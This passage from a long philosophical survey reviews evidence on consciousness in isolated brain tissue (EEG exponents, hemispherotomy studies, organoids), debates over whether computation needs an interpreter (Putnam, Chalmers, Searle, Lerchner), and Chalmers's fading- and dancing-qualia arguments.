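The slope b is the spectral exponent. If b is −1, power halves each time the frequency doubles, and if b is −2, it falls to a quarter. The exponent becomes more negative in deep sleep and under many anaesthetics, as slow waves make up more of the total power. A damaged brain may produce weaker waves at every frequency because it contains less tissue, but this lowers a without changing b.

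Researchers trust both measures because they agree with what people do or say, sometimes after a delay. In *Islands of Awareness or Cortical Complexity?* (2020), Cecconi, Laureys and Annen object that no such check is possible for a true island of awareness. They give the example of a doctor who has learned from human patients that a temperature of 40°C means illness, and who therefore concludes that a healthy bird, whose normal temperature is about 40°C, is sick. Slices of cortex in a dish have scored 0.2 on a version of the complexity index, which would indicate unconsciousness in a human, and the three researchers ask whether anyone may conclude from this that the slices are unconscious.

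They also doubt that complexity is enough for experience, since an unconscious network might be complex too. Experience seems to have other features, such as a first-person perspective and a sense of the present moment, which a single number might not measure.

Bayne and colleagues replied that a marker of consciousness need not define it, just as crying can indicate pain without being what pain is. They agreed that scores from slices and from whole human brains aren't directly comparable, because they come from different techniques at different scales. But they pointed out that anyone who attributes consciousness to animals already relies on signs first tested in people. They also argued that complexity is more than a convenient correlate, because it might explain why experience is both unified and rich.

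The bird example is a weaker objection in the case of the woman in the tank than in the case of a slice of tissue. Before the operation, researchers could measure her brain while she was awake, dreaming and in dreamless sleep, ask her about each state, and use the results to make a scale. They couldn't be sure that the scale still applied after surgery, but it would be based on her own brain, whereas the bird example applies a doctor's rule for humans to another species.

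The objection is strongest against cerebral organoids, small three-dimensional structures grown from stem cells that resemble parts of a developing brain. Some produce complex waves with features of a premature baby's EEG. Organoids have never had a body or a world, so researchers have no earlier reports to calibrate a measure against, and any experience in organoids might accompany quite different activity than it does in people. Researchers who look for familiar waves could therefore attribute experience to an organoid that has none, or miss it in one that does. In 2020 organoids still lacked blood vessels, and Scientific American reports that most scientists don't think they are close to consciousness.

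### Half a brain with its connections cut

Hemispherotomy has given researchers their best chance to study a large piece of human brain in isolation. Surgeons perform it, mostly on children, when one damaged hemisphere causes severe seizures that drugs can't control. They cut the hemisphere's connections to the other hemisphere, the thalamus and the brainstem, but leave it in the skull with its blood supply. The isolation may not be perfect, because some hemispheres still receive signals from the nose and a few other fibres may survive.

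After the operation, the child talks, plays and goes to school using the other hemisphere. People who have had one hemisphere removed entirely are also conscious. Half a brain can therefore be enough for experience if it keeps its connections to the deeper structures, but the disconnected half has lost those connections.

*Complete hemispherotomy leads to lateralized functional organization and lower level of consciousness* (Blauwblomme, Demertzi and colleagues, 2020) describes two boys examined about three years after surgery to disconnect one hemisphere. The team used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks neural activity indirectly through changes in blood oxygen. The correlation between the two hemispheres' signals was 0.09 in one boy and 0.03 in the other, compared with typical values of 0.50 and 0.75 in healthy children of their ages. Blood flow in the disconnected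 hemisphere was also low. But within that hemisphere, activity in regions that normally work together still rose and fell together in all six networks the team examined.

Blood vessels can distort the results of this kind of scan because both halves of the brain share them. In the younger boy, the isolated hemisphere seemed to be communicating with the cerebellum, although surgeons had cut the route between them. The apparent link disappeared when the team removed the signal from a large vein at the top of the head. The networks inside the hemisphere remained after the same correction, which makes it more likely that they reflect the activity of neurons.

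The team also tried to estimate how conscious each hemisphere of the older boy was. They trained a computer program on scans of 45 adults with severe brain damage. Twenty-six were in a minimally conscious state, meaning they sometimes followed a command or tracked a moving object, and 19 were in a vegetative state and showed only reflexes. The program estimated a 0.96 probability that the boy's connected hemisphere belonged with the minimally conscious patients, and a 0.65 probability that the isolated one did.

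Colombo and colleagues describe the isolated hemisphere as resembling the minimally conscious patients, whereas the original paper places it nearer the vegetative ones. The probability of 0.65 can't support much either way, though it seems to favour the first reading, because the program had no category for healthy people. It could classify the boy's working hemisphere as minimally conscious at best, even though he attended an ordinary high school and spoke three languages. Blauwblomme and colleagues themselves treat the result as indicative rather than as a model of consciousness in isolated tissue.

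Bauer, Gauvry and colleagues (2026), in *Default-mode network activity is retained in the isolated hemisphere*, scanned a larger group of 26 people after hemispherotomy and compared them with 24 healthy people. They studied the default-mode network, which becomes more active when people daydream, remember or think about the future. In 18 of the patients, damage covered too much of the network's usual area in the isolated hemisphere, so only eight isolated hemispheres were suitable for analysis.

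In those eight, the team chose a point in the network near the back of the brain and looked for areas whose signals rose and fell with it. Its link to a region near the front was still present and not significantly different from that in healthy brains. In a healthy brain, some areas outside the network also tend to become less active when the network becomes more active. This opposing pattern was significantly weaker in the isolated hemispheres. Patients with disorders of consciousness also lose it, and Bauer and colleagues suggest that any consciousness in the isolated hemisphere may be at a lower level than in ordinary waking.

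The team had scans from before the operation for two of the patients. In both, a network that had spanned the whole brain became two separate ones, but five months after surgery, the isolated half in one patient no longer showed the link to the front. They add that signals near the midline may have leaked from one hemisphere into the other during processing.

Colombo and colleagues measured electrical activity instead. They searched a Milan hospital's records and found ten children with suitable EEGs from before and after surgery. Surgeons had disconnected a whole hemisphere in seven of the children and a large region at the back and side of one hemisphere in the other three. The children were awake during the recordings, and some were watching cartoons. The later recordings were made between seven months and almost three years after the operation. The team discarded every stretch that contained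 epileptic activity.

The spectral exponent fell in the disconnected cortex of all ten children. The team compared the new values with recordings from 44 healthy children asleep during a daytime nap. Non-REM sleep has three stages, from N1, the lightest, to N3, the deepest. On average, this cortex had been close to N1 before surgery, probably in part because it was already damaged, and was between N2 and N3 afterwards. The connected hemisphere stayed in the range of wakefulness.

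However, the slow waves were smaller and longer than in healthy sleepers, and the team found no spindles, the short bursts of faster waves that the thalamus produces during sleep.

### How the scans and the EEGs fit together

The scans showed organised networks, while the EEGs showed something like deep sleep. The methods measure different things, which is enough to explain the difference, although the patients came from different hospitals and might in principle have differed too. Bauer and colleagues analysed changes in blood oxygen that take between about 12 and 110 seconds, and a scan of this kind can't follow a slow wave, which lasts roughly a second.

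Networks like these also persist in deep sleep, under general anaesthesia and in coma. Blauwblomme and colleagues suggest that the brain's wiring may be enough to maintain them, and their surgeons had left the main fibre bundles within the hemisphere uncut. An isolated hemisphere could therefore keep its networks while producing slow waves.

Bauer and colleagues regard default-mode activity as necessary for consciousness but not sufficient. Colombo and colleagues point out that psychedelic drugs can disrupt the network while people have vivid experiences, which makes even its necessity doubtful. If the network can break down during experience and persist without experience, finding it in an isolated hemisphere doesn't reveal much about whether anyone is dreaming there.

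The EEG is more informative, because studies of people woken from sleep have linked strong slow waves to fewer reports of dreams. This is plausibly because slow waves interrupt communication between areas of the cortex, which many researchers think is necessary for experience. Colombo and colleagues provisionally infer that awareness in the isolated cortex is reduced or absent.

There are several reasons for caution about inferring unconsciousness from slow waves in an EEG. In one large survey, people woken from N3, the deepest stage of non-REM sleep, reported some experience about 30 percent of the time. Some people with Angelman syndrome, a rare genetic condition, have very strong slow waves while awake and conscious. Similar waves can accompany experience under psychedelics and deep sedation. The reports used to test such inferences may also miss experiences because, as Ruby argued, someone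 who says she had no dream may have forgotten one.

Researchers have tried to make the test more precise by distinguishing two types of slow wave. Type I waves are large, steep and widespread, and they precede a burst of fast activity. People woken after them often report dreams. Type II waves are small, shallow and local, and people woken after them tend to report nothing. The waves in the isolated cortex look like type II, though 19 electrodes are too few to confirm this.

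This resemblance is weaker evidence of unconsciousness than it appears. Type I waves seem to depend on arousing signals from the brainstem and thalamus, so a severed hemisphere couldn't produce them even if it were conscious. Their absence confirms that the surgeons cut the connections, but Cecconi and colleagues doubt that it indicates unconsciousness in a disconnected hemisphere as it does in a sleeper.

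Scalp electrodes can also miss activity in a small area. In people who sleepwalk or have related disorders, electrodes inside the brain have recorded patches of waking activity while the scalp recording showed deep sleep. In one patient with a disconnected piece of frontal lobe, however, such electrodes recorded bursts and silences typical of very deep anaesthesia. The complexity index could add better evidence, but the pulse used to measure it might provoke seizures in tissue prone to them. Colombo and colleagues propose testing whether an isolated hemisphere that still receives signals from the nose can tell familiar smells from unfamiliar ones.

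### What a whole brain would keep

Even if every severed hemisphere is unconscious, the woman in the tank may still be dreaming. Her surgeons removed her whole brain, so her cortex is still connected to her thalamus and brainstem.

The EEG study suggests that this difference matters. The operation cut all the links between the two hemispheres, but activity slowed significantly only in the hemisphere that had also lost its deeper connections. Animal experiments support this. When researchers cut the fibres beneath a piece of cortex about 10 by 6 millimetres, it produced only occasional bursts of activity, while a piece of 30 by 20 millimetres produced steady slow waves of about one per second. A large enough sheet of cortex seems to produce slow waves on its own.

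A whole brain that loses its senses is a different case. In severe Guillain–Barré syndrome, the cortex receives almost nothing from outside but keeps its brainstem and thalamus. The EEG early in the illness is normal or only slightly slow, which suggests that losing sensation isn't enough to put the cortex into something like deep sleep.

What we can learn about the woman from a severed hemisphere also depends on whether the deeper structures only cause experience or are part of its physical basis. If they only keep the cortex active enough, electrical or chemical stimulation might replace them and a severed hemisphere might become conscious, as Bayne and colleagues suggest. If they are part of the physical basis, stimulating the cortex could never be enough, but a whole removed brain, which includes them, could still have experiences. Different structures may also play different roles. For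 example, the brainstem might only arouse the cortex, while parts of the thalamus that join distant areas might be part of the physical basis.

On either view, an unconscious hemisphere gives little reason to think that a whole brain would be unconscious. Finding that a severed hemisphere dreams would matter much more, because it would show that a human cortex can have experiences with no working connection to a body, a brainstem or a thalamus. It would then be hard to deny that a brain with its brainstem and thalamus intact could also have experiences without a body.

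Surgeons removing a "whole" brain must still decide where to cut. The BrainEx team cut above the medulla, the lowest part of the brainstem, which helps to control breathing and heartbeat. Surgeons who did the same to the woman would remove part of the system her brain uses to regulate her body. If this regulation is part of experience, as Cosmelli and Thompson think it may be, a difference of a few centimetres in where they cut would matter a great deal.

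The obvious next experiment would be to sustain a large animal's brain from soon after its death, without inhibitors in the fluid, and test its response to magnetic pulses. Bayne and colleagues say that organised spontaneous activity in such a brain would immediately raise the question of whether it was aware. A response as varied as a dreaming person's would be strong evidence of experience to anyone who already thinks experience depends on activity within the brain. Cosmelli and Thompson could reply that everyone whose reports helped calibrate the test had a living body.

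## Whether a computer still computes when nobody is left to interpret it, 1988 to 2026

After the last human dies, the voltages in the sealed building's computer keep changing as before, but nobody is left who could say what they stand for. Some philosophers think a machine doesn't run a program without such a person. If they are right, a computational functionalist has to accept either that the simulated people stopped having experiences when the last human died, or that they never had any.

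### Putnam's rock

Hilary Putnam, who wrote about dreams and brains in vats, helped found computational functionalism in the 1960s but had turned against it by 1988. In an appendix to his book *Representation and Reality*, he offered a proof that every ordinary object carries out every computation of a certain simple kind. Chalmers (1996) quotes much of the proof and tries to answer it in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*

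A finite-state automaton is a list of states with a rule for which state follows which. Putnam began with automata that receive no input. On the definition he seems to have used, an object implements such an automaton if we can pair the object's physical states with the automaton's states so that each physical state leads to the one the rule requires next. Here is a small program that counts from 0 to 3 in binary and then starts again:

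00 → 01 → 10 → 11 → 00

Now take a rock that lies in a field from noon until four minutes past. Its atoms vibrate, the sun warms it and radiation reaches it from outside, so its complete physical state is never exactly the same twice. Call its condition during the first minute r1, during the second r2, and so on, and pair them like this:

r1 = 00, r2 = 01, r3 = 10, r4 = 11

Each minute the rock enters the state that the program requires next, so it has counted to 3. If we pair the same four conditions with red, red and amber, green, and amber, the rock has run the program of a British traffic light. It can also run a program that alternates between A and B if we pair r1 and r3 with A, and r2 and r4 with B. Putnam's own example was a rock that goes through ABABABA in seven minutes.

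A longer program only requires dividing the time more finely. If running a program were enough for experience, every rock would have every experience that a program of this kind could produce. Putnam thought this refuted computational functionalism, but the roboticist Hans Moravec later accepted that all such interpretations are equally real.

If Putnam's result holds, the computer would go on running the simulation after the last human died. The unwelcome consequence is that the walls of the building would be running it too.

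### What Chalmers requires

David Chalmers objects that Putnam's pairing describes only what happened to the rock on one occasion. Many people first object that Putnam's groupings are unnatural, since r1 and r3 have nothing in common except that we paired both with A. Chalmers doesn't rely on this objection because he sees no objective line between natural and unnatural states that could settle whether something has a mind.

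If a cloud had covered the sun at one minute past noon, the rock would have gone from r1 into some condition that isn't on the list. A real counter goes from 00 to 01 whether or not the sun is shining. The pairing also covers only the transitions that happened. The two-bit counter has four transitions, and the rock went through three of them. Nothing in the pairing ensures that the rock would go from 11 back to 00.

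The number of states in a binary counter doubles with each added bit, so a ten-bit counter has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states and has to make the correct transition from each. If it starts at zero and runs for three steps, 1,021 of those transitions never occur, but it must still be true that the counter would make them if it were in the right states. Chalmers therefore requires that, for every transition in the program, if the system were in a physical state matching the first program state, however it got there, it would go into a physical state matching the next.

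He then shows that a rock can meet even this condition. He assumes the rock contains a "clock", which reliably passes through a series of states whatever happens around it, and a "dial", which stays in whatever state it is put in. Radioactive decay might serve as the clock and a scratch as the dial. We can write the rock's state as [clock, dial]. During the actual run the dial is at 1, so the rock goes through [1,1], [2,1], [3,1] and so on, and we pair these with the states the program passes through. If a program state never comes up in that run, we pair it with [1,2], the state the rock would have started in if the scratch had been different. We then pair [2,2] and [3,2] with the program states that would come next. We repeat this with other dial settings until every program state has a partner. The rock then satisfies all the required transitions, including those that never happen.

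Chalmers concludes that automata without input are too simple to describe a mind, because their states follow one another in a line or a loop. Input adds branches, since the next state then depends on both the current state and the input. But he finds that this isn't enough either. One machine might output 0 for every number it receives, while another works out whether the number is prime and then outputs 0 regardless. If the first machine also has a dial and keeps a record of its inputs, we can pair its states with those of the second and satisfy every condition for implementation, even though the first machine never tests whether a number is prime.

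His remedy is to require separate parts. He describes the state of a computation as a row of components, and each component has to correspond to a different region of the physical system. The two-bit counter has a left digit and a right digit, which follow these rules:

new right = the opposite of old right

new left = old left ⊕ old right

One region of the rock must now stand for the left digit and another for the right. If someone altered the right-hand region, the left-hand region would have to behave differently at the next step. Two ends of a rock don't affect each other this way. For the ten-bit counter, the rock would have to change to the correct next combination from any of the 1,024 combinations in which someone could set its ten regions. A program that simulates a brain has vastly more than ten components, so hardly anything would run it by accident.

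No user appears anywhere in this definition. The abandoned computer meets it as well after the last death as before.

Chalmers says that a person who is blind, deaf and paralysed still has the capacity for input, because her state would change appropriately if something stimulated her optic nerve or visual cortex. The same holds for the dreaming brain in the tank. It also holds for the abandoned computer, which no longer receives input, because somebody could alter its memory, even if nobody ever will. So neither belongs with the inputless automata that a clock and a dial can imitate. In any case, both consist of parts that affect one another, unlike the rock's clock and dial.

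This defence excludes the rock by appealing to transitions that never occur, but Maudlin's machine Olympia, with its idle spare Klara, made such transitions look irrelevant to experience. Chalmers mentions Maudlin's argument in a footnote and says it needs a treatment of its own. In his 2002 rejoinder, *Counterfactuals cannot count*, the computer scientist Mark Bishop argued that transitions that never occur cannot affect whether a system is conscious. A functionalist who agrees with Bishop needs another reason to deny that rocks are conscious. The requirement of separate parts might help if it is read as requiring the parts to actually affect one another, but Chalmers states it in terms of what the parts would do from every combination of their states.

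### One machine, two computations

Chalmers's conditions don't guarantee that a machine runs only one program. Suppose an electronic gate has two inputs, each at a low, medium or high voltage. Its output is low if both inputs are low, high if both are high, and medium otherwise. If we count both medium and high as "true", the output is true whenever at least one input is true, so the gate computes OR. If we count only high as "true", the output is true only when both inputs are, so it computes AND.

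Both descriptions are correct for every input, so the gate implements both functions. It differs from Putnam's rock because no grouping of voltages will make the gate play chess. But if a simple gate can compute two functions at once, a large computer might too. The philosopher Shagrir argues that some systems would then have to have different minds at once, and that this counts against the idea that running the right program is enough for a mind.

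A functionalist could accept that if two programs really run on the abandoned computer, it may contain two subjects, just as one stretch of road can belong to two bus routes. That seems less strange for two unrelated simulated people than for two minds that share every circuit and differ only in how we group the voltages. One could also look for a rule that picks out a single level of description. Integrated information theory, for example, selects the level at which the system's causal power over itself is greatest. Ma and Kanai discuss several such rules and acknowledge that different rules may select different levels in the same machine.

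Either way, the number of people outside the machine doesn't enter into it. The gate computed both AND and OR before anyone noticed.

### Searle's wall

John Searle went further in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, his 1990 address to the American Philosophical Association. He said that the wall behind him was running WordStar, a word processor of the time, because some pattern of molecule movements in it had the same structure as the program. By his reasoning, a large enough wall would be running every program, including any that the brain runs.

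*Searle's Argument*, a standard reconstruction, starts from the premise that anything can be viewed as manipulating symbols and infers that symbols are no part of the physics of anything. If that were Searle's whole argument, Chalmers would have refuted it by showing that walls don't run WordStar. But Searle thought a better definition of computation could probably exclude the wall, and he listed causal relations among a program's states as one thing it might include. He thought the deeper problem would remain. Preston therefore separates the argument about the wall from a second argument, which Searle repeated in a 1992 book. The second argument is that computation consists of operations on symbols, and nothing is a symbol except to someone who treats it as one, so nothing computes except relative to such a person.

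Searle compared computers with carburettors. A carburettor can be brass or steel, but it has to mix fuel with air, so nobody could make one out of pigeons. Philosophers had, however, described computers made of water pipes, pigeons trained to peck, or cats that pull open gates to get at mice. Searle thought we can make a computer out of nearly anything because being a computer is a matter of someone assigning 0s and 1s, not a physical effect.

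This went further than his better-known Chinese Room argument of 1980, in which a man who doesn't understand Chinese answers written questions in Chinese by following rules for manipulating the characters. In 1980 Searle accepted that the computer has symbols and denied only that it understands them. Now he denied that it has symbols by itself, and said he should have seen this ten years earlier.

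Searle saw no difficulty with the computers people buy, because each user supplies the interpretation. He called this user a homunculus, after the little man inside the head who, in bad theories of vision, looks at its pictures. "Without the homunculus there is no computation, just an electronic circuit," he wrote. On this view, after the last person died, the voltages in the sealed building would keep changing, but nothing would be computed.

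He made an exception for people. Someone who does long division on paper is consciously following the rules, so she is computing even if nobody else interprets her that way. A calculator only behaves as if it followed rules, so it computes only under someone's interpretation. On his view, then, both the last human's own computation and that of her machines would end when she died.

### Banknotes, clocks and calculators

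A banknote without people is only paper, but a clock without people is different, and a computer may be too. Lerchner (2026) writes in *The Abstraction Fallacy* that a clock with nobody to read it is only metal moving according to the laws of mechanics and contains no "time". No angle of the hands means three o'clock by itself, but after the last person died, the hour hand would still go round twice a day. A visitor from another planet who knew nothing of human customs could discover that the hand's position changed with the sun's and use it to tell how much of the day was left.

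The visitor could learn even more from a calculator. By pressing keys and recording which shapes lit up, she could find that the machine combined shapes the way addition combines numbers. She might choose different numerals from ours, or count the digits from the other end. But she couldn't interpret it as multiplying, because her predictions would fail within the first few sums she tried. Searle could reply that the machine computes after she arrives because she has become its interpreter, but it could already combine shapes this way before she came.

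One might still say that the calculator has lost its function. This depends on what gives an artefact a function in the first place:

- If it is current use, the function lapses with the last user. Searle's remark that an object found in nature functions as a chair only for those who use or regard it as one fits this view.
- If it is the maker's intention, the function survives, because it remains true that engineers built the machine to add. Searle explains a computer's behaviour by its program in much this way. He compares it with explaining a book's opening by saying that the book is *Anna Karenina*, and Tolstoy has been dead since 1910.
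- If it is what the artefact contributes to the goals of living things, the function ends when no living thing benefits. Simulated people might count as beneficiaries of the abandoned computer, since it keeps them going, but only if we already know that they exist and have goals.

The choice makes little difference. A windmill may lose its purpose when the last miller dies, but it goes on grinding if there is grain between the stones. If the computer in the sealed building lost its function, we might no longer be able to say that a memory chip stuck at 0 had gone wrong, only that it had changed. The pattern of causes in the rest of the machine would stay the same. The important question is whether computing is more like grinding, which can continue without people, or more like being worth ten dollars, which depends on people accepting something as money.

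### Computing without labels

Ronald Endicott replied to Searle in *Searle, Syntax, and Observer Relativity* (1996). One of his complaints, which White quotes, is that Searle uses "intrinsic" with an "exasperating proliferation of meanings". When Searle says that symbols aren't intrinsic to physics, he sometimes means that the physical facts don't determine which symbols a machine has, sometimes that we can't define a symbol in the vocabulary of physics, and more often that symbols aren't really there.

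Even if "computer" isn't a term of physics, a machine could still compute with no one left to interpret it. Physicists have no definition of a predator in terms of mass and charge, but a wolf would hunt deer on a planet where no one had ever used the word. To reach his conclusion about the abandoned machine, Searle needs the stronger claim that the physical facts leave open what the machine computes until someone decides.

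The mechanistic account of computation, which the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini developed, denies that someone has to assign the 0s and 1s. According to Ma and Kanai's summary, a computing mechanism is an organised system whose parts process certain states according to a rule, and we identify each part by what it contributes to the whole. The states are "medium-independent", which means that the rule concerns only differences between them, and voltages, cogs or water levels could all supply those differences. The account therefore still allows pigeons to carry out a computation.

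The grouping of voltages into digits is a good test of whether computation needs an interpreter. Suppose a gate switches at 2.5 volts. It responds the same way to 2.0 and 2.1 volts and differently to 2.9, even if nobody is there. So the grouping isn't a convention, although the names "0" and "1" are, and we could swap them.

Ma and Kanai divide identifying a computation into three stages. Someone who reads a series of voltages as Beethoven's Fifth or as share prices is choosing labels, and they agree with Searle that this choice is entirely up to the interpreter. A scientist also has to decide where the system ends, which variables to track and which disturbances to consider. After that, they argue, the system's own responses determine the level at which its organisation operates. They point out that, unlike a label, a choice of variables can be mistaken about the machine. If a scientist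 divides a circuit board into squares without regard to the wiring and predicts that changing one square will affect its neighbour, her prediction will fail when she tests it.

Their second requirement is that the variables constrain one another. A strip made of two metals bends as it warms, whatever anyone calls it, but at that level of description only one thing about it varies. So it has some organisation that doesn't depend on observers, but not enough to be a candidate for experience. The two requirements describe what a computation would have to be like if experience depended on it, and aren't meant to establish that anything is conscious.

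*From Maps to Metabolism*, which Bishop co-authored, replies that this constrains the observer but doesn't remove the need for one. Physical facts alone don't settle where a system's boundary lies or what counts as one of its states, so somebody has to choose. Ma and Kanai concede that scientists make these choices, but they don't think the choices create what the scientists then find. Similarly, a geographer's decision about where a mountain ends doesn't change the height of its summit.

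This answer works for most purposes, but less well for experience. If a mountain has several equally good boundaries, nothing important depends on which we use, but whether someone in the computer is in pain ought to have a definite answer. Kanai and Ma's mathematical version of the theory also depends on the choice of boundary, because a system's behaviour determines its structure once someone has fixed the points where the system and the world can act on each other. A theory that depends on whether an abandoned computer's keyboards count as part of its boundary, even though nobody will touch them again, is not quite complete. This is a reason to want a better theory of boundaries, not to think that the boundaries vanished with the last human.

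### Lerchner's mapmaker

In March 2026 Alexander Lerchner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, published the most detailed recent argument that computation depends on someone who is already conscious. PPC Land's *Google DeepMind researcher argues AI can never be conscious* (2026) notes that he does not speak for his employer. He starts from the usual definition of implementation, in which a mapping f connects a machine's physical states p and p′ with the states A and A′ of a computation:

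f(p) = A and f(p′) = A′

The machine implements the program if the laws of physics take physical state p to p′ whenever the program takes state A to A′. Lerchner asks what each of these terms refers to, and argues in five steps.

1. A is a concept, such as red or pain. An organism forms the concept of red by meeting many red things and keeping what those experiences have in common. Therefore a concept exists only in something that has had experiences.
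2. p is a physical state, such as a voltage, and means nothing by itself.
3. Physical states at this scale vary continuously. A transistor may settle at 5 volts, but that only suppresses noise. To treat many slightly different voltages as a single symbol, someone has to impose a finite alphabet on them, which Lerchner calls "alphabetization".
4. f is therefore an association in the mind of an experiencing agent, the "mapmaker". He avoids the word "observer" because it suggests someone who only looks on.
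5. So experience has to come before computation. Functionalists think that physics gives rise to computation and computation to consciousness. In Lerchner's order, physics gives rise to consciousness, consciousness to concepts, and concepts to computation.

In his view, saying that a program produces an experiencing subject is like saying that a map could produce the person who drew it, and making the map more complicated would not help.

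He considers the objection that consciousness emerges from complicated computation as wetness emerges from water molecules. He replies that wetness comes from what the molecules physically do, whereas a description gains no physical powers by becoming longer. A graphics processor that simulates photosynthesis, for example, makes no glucose. Others suggest giving the computer cameras and limbs. He grants that this would tie its symbols to the things they stand for, but says that a weather model connected to live sensors still isn't an atmosphere. He answers Piccinini with a series of voltages that could stand for a melody, the same melody backwards, or share prices. Nothing in the voltages favours one of these readings over the others, so he concludes that an interpreter must decide which symbols the mechanism's physical states represent.

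### Whether symbols need someone to have made them

The melody is a poor model of the abandoned computer because a device that steps through one fixed series of voltages has so little structure that many descriptions fit it. Chalmers's clock and dial have the same weakness. A simulated brain is more like the calculator, because it would respond in a particular way to each of an enormous number of disturbances, and a description has to get every response right. Lerchner answers that choosing the disturbances already amounts to choosing an alphabet. But as Ma and Kanai point out, experiments can refute only one of these choices.

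Step 1 seems to me the weakest point of many such arguments, and it is the weakest here.

In the usual definition of implementation, A doesn't have to be a concept. The states of the two-bit counter are only positions in a table of transitions, and the counter can pass from 01 to 10 without any concept of the number 2. If A is only a position in a table, it can exist without anyone having had an experience, and the rest of the argument doesn't follow. Lerchner calls such states floating abstractions with no physical history. But a functionalist can say that the physical pattern described by the table is what matters, and that pattern has a history and effects.

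*Computation enables action exploding the simulation fallacy*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, makes two further objections and passes on a third from Alex Bogdan. Bogdan thinks that Lerchner assumes having a concept already requires experience, and so risks "deciding the issue by definition". This is the same difficulty with the first step. Lerchner does discuss programs that sort data into clusters without supervision. He says that a cluster of red things isn't the concept of red unless an experience of red anchors it, which may be true but is close to what he set out to prove.

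The essay's first objection to its own argument is that the mapmaker must be part of the brain, so its work might itself be a kind of computation. Lerchner had already denied that there is any decoder in the head. He says the mapmaker is the whole organism, which doesn't choose where to divide the world into states, because its metabolism does this directly. This answer weakens his third step. If an organism's physical make-up can divide a continuous world into separate states without anyone interpreting the organism, then this division doesn't always need an interpreter. He would have to explain why a cell's threshold can do it and a transistor's can't. His explanation is that the organism has experiences, but this assumes that the computer has none, which the argument was supposed to show.

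The other objection, that manipulating symbols obviously changes the world, as when a robot closes its gripper, misses Lerchner's point. He agrees that the robot's voltages move the gripper, and denies only that the meaning of the symbols plays any part in causing this. He writes that a logic gate switches because a voltage has crossed a threshold, not because something hurts.

### The dreaming brain has no interpreter either

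A neuron also fires because a voltage crosses a threshold. If that showed that pain plays no part in what a circuit does, it would also show that pain plays no part in what the brain of the woman in the tank does when she dreams of treading on a nail. Lerchner would say that her pain *is* a physical process in her brain and so has that process's effects. A functionalist can likewise say that a simulated person's pain is a process in the chip and has that process's effects. To treat the two cases differently, Lerchner needs a reason to think that the brain's physics is the right kind and the chip's is not, and facts about symbols don't provide one.

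A scientist who recorded the dreamer's neurons could also pair their firing with a melody, with the melody reversed, or with yesterday's share prices. The firing gives no reason to prefer one of these pairings, yet nobody would conclude from this that she isn't dreaming. So a physical process's fitting many interpretations is not evidence that it lacks experience.

Searle and Lerchner can welcome this result, because they never thought that her dream depended on an interpretation. They argue that her experience exists whether or not anyone interprets her brain, but that a computation exists only if someone interprets the machine, so her experience can't consist in a computation. The argument is valid, and the dream makes its first premise very plausible. Chalmers, Piccinini, and Ma and Kanai accept that premise but reject the second.

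Lerchner's theory is less clear about a brain in a tank than about a dreamer in bed. He writes that a brain can combine the concepts of red, whale and flying into an experience of something nobody has ever encountered. That is a fair description of dreaming, and the woman formed her concepts long before the operation. But he also identifies the mapmaker with the entire organism and says that its concepts consist of the organism's metabolic activity. Most of the woman's body is gone, though her neurons still metabolise with the support of a pump and a tank of chemicals. Block disagreed with Cosmelli and Thompson about whether that is enough.

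The claim that computation needs an interpreter is therefore separate from the claim that experience needs one, and what happens in the sealed building depends on which of them are true. If neither is true, the computer goes on computing after the last human dies, and if its computation was enough for experience before then, it is still enough afterwards.

If instead only the first is true, as Searle and Lerchner think, the computation ends with the last human, but experience never depended on it. Searle allowed that a machine could think if it had causal powers equal to a brain's, and Lerchner allows that something non-biological might have experiences because of its physical make-up. He adds that whether a chip had experiences would not depend on which program it ran. That doesn't follow, because different programs send different currents through the same chip, and those are physical differences.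 Either way, the last human's death would not change whether a chip had the physical powers needed for experience.

The death of a simulation's last interpreter would affect its experience only if experience consisted in computation and computation needed a living interpreter. A simulated man would then stop feeling pain when that interpreter died, even though the machine kept running exactly as before. The interpreter's own experience would also require someone to interpret her brain, and that person's experience would require someone else. The last human alive would have no interpreter, so on this view her experience would have ended when the second-to-last human died.

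## Simulated people whom nobody watches: arguments of the 1980s and 1990s

A computer still running after the last human dies can contain experience only if computation can produce it. The main argument that it can involves replacing an ordinary brain's neurons, one at a time, with electronic parts that do the same work. Philosophers had discussed such replacements since 1980, but the best-known version is in Chalmers's *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995).

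### Replacing a brain neuron by neuron

Chalmers argues that experience depends on a brain's functional organisation, which consists of the brain's parts, the states each part can be in, and how each part's next state depends on the other parts and on input, regardless of what the parts are made of. He claims that two systems have the same experiences if they have the same organisation, in enough detail to determine everything they would do. Some of his opponents hold that even a perfect silicon duplicate of a human being would feel nothing, because experience depends on the nature of carbon. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) discusses this objection.

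Suppose these opponents are right, and a robot whose chips match a man's neurons one for one feels nothing. The man is at a basketball game. He sees bright red and yellow uniforms, hears the crowd roar and has a throbbing headache. Surgeons replace one of his neurons with a chip that receives and sends the same electrical and chemical signals as the neuron did. They then replace the rest one by one. He had these experiences at the start and has none at the end, so he must lose them during the replacement.

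He might lose all his experiences at once. Replacing a single neuron would then take him from vividly experiencing a basketball game to experiencing nothing, and the surgeons could switch his experience on and off by swapping that neuron and its chip back and forth. Chalmers finds this hard to believe because no known fundamental law contains such a jump.

Otherwise, the experiences fade. Halfway through, a man Chalmers calls Joe sees pale pink, hears a distant rumble and feels a slight twinge. But the parts of his brain still affect one another as they always did, so he exclaims about the bright red uniforms and complains about his headache. He is alert and reasons well, yet he is wrong about almost everything he is experiencing. Chalmers thinks this is very unlikely too, and concludes that the experiences neither fade nor vanish.

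Searle imagined that the patient would know he was going blind and want to cry out, but would hear his own voice say that he saw a red object. Chalmers answers that a new belief requires some change in how the brain works. The remaining neurons are doing just what they did when the patient believed he could see, so nothing in his head could amount to horror or a wish to cry out.

A second argument concerns the possibility that chips produce different experiences, such as blue where neurons produce red. If they do, replacing some tenth of the brain must make a noticeable difference, because ten unnoticeable steps can't lead from red to blue. The surgeons install the chips for that tenth alongside the neurons and add a switch. Whenever someone flips it, the apple on the man's desk changes colour for him, but he doesn't notice, even though he is staring at it.

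Chalmers offers these arguments as reasons to find his principle plausible, not as proof. They don't cover a brain whose neurons no chip could imitate. If neurons did something that no computer could calculate, a simulated brain would lack the right organisation, and his principle wouldn't apply to it.

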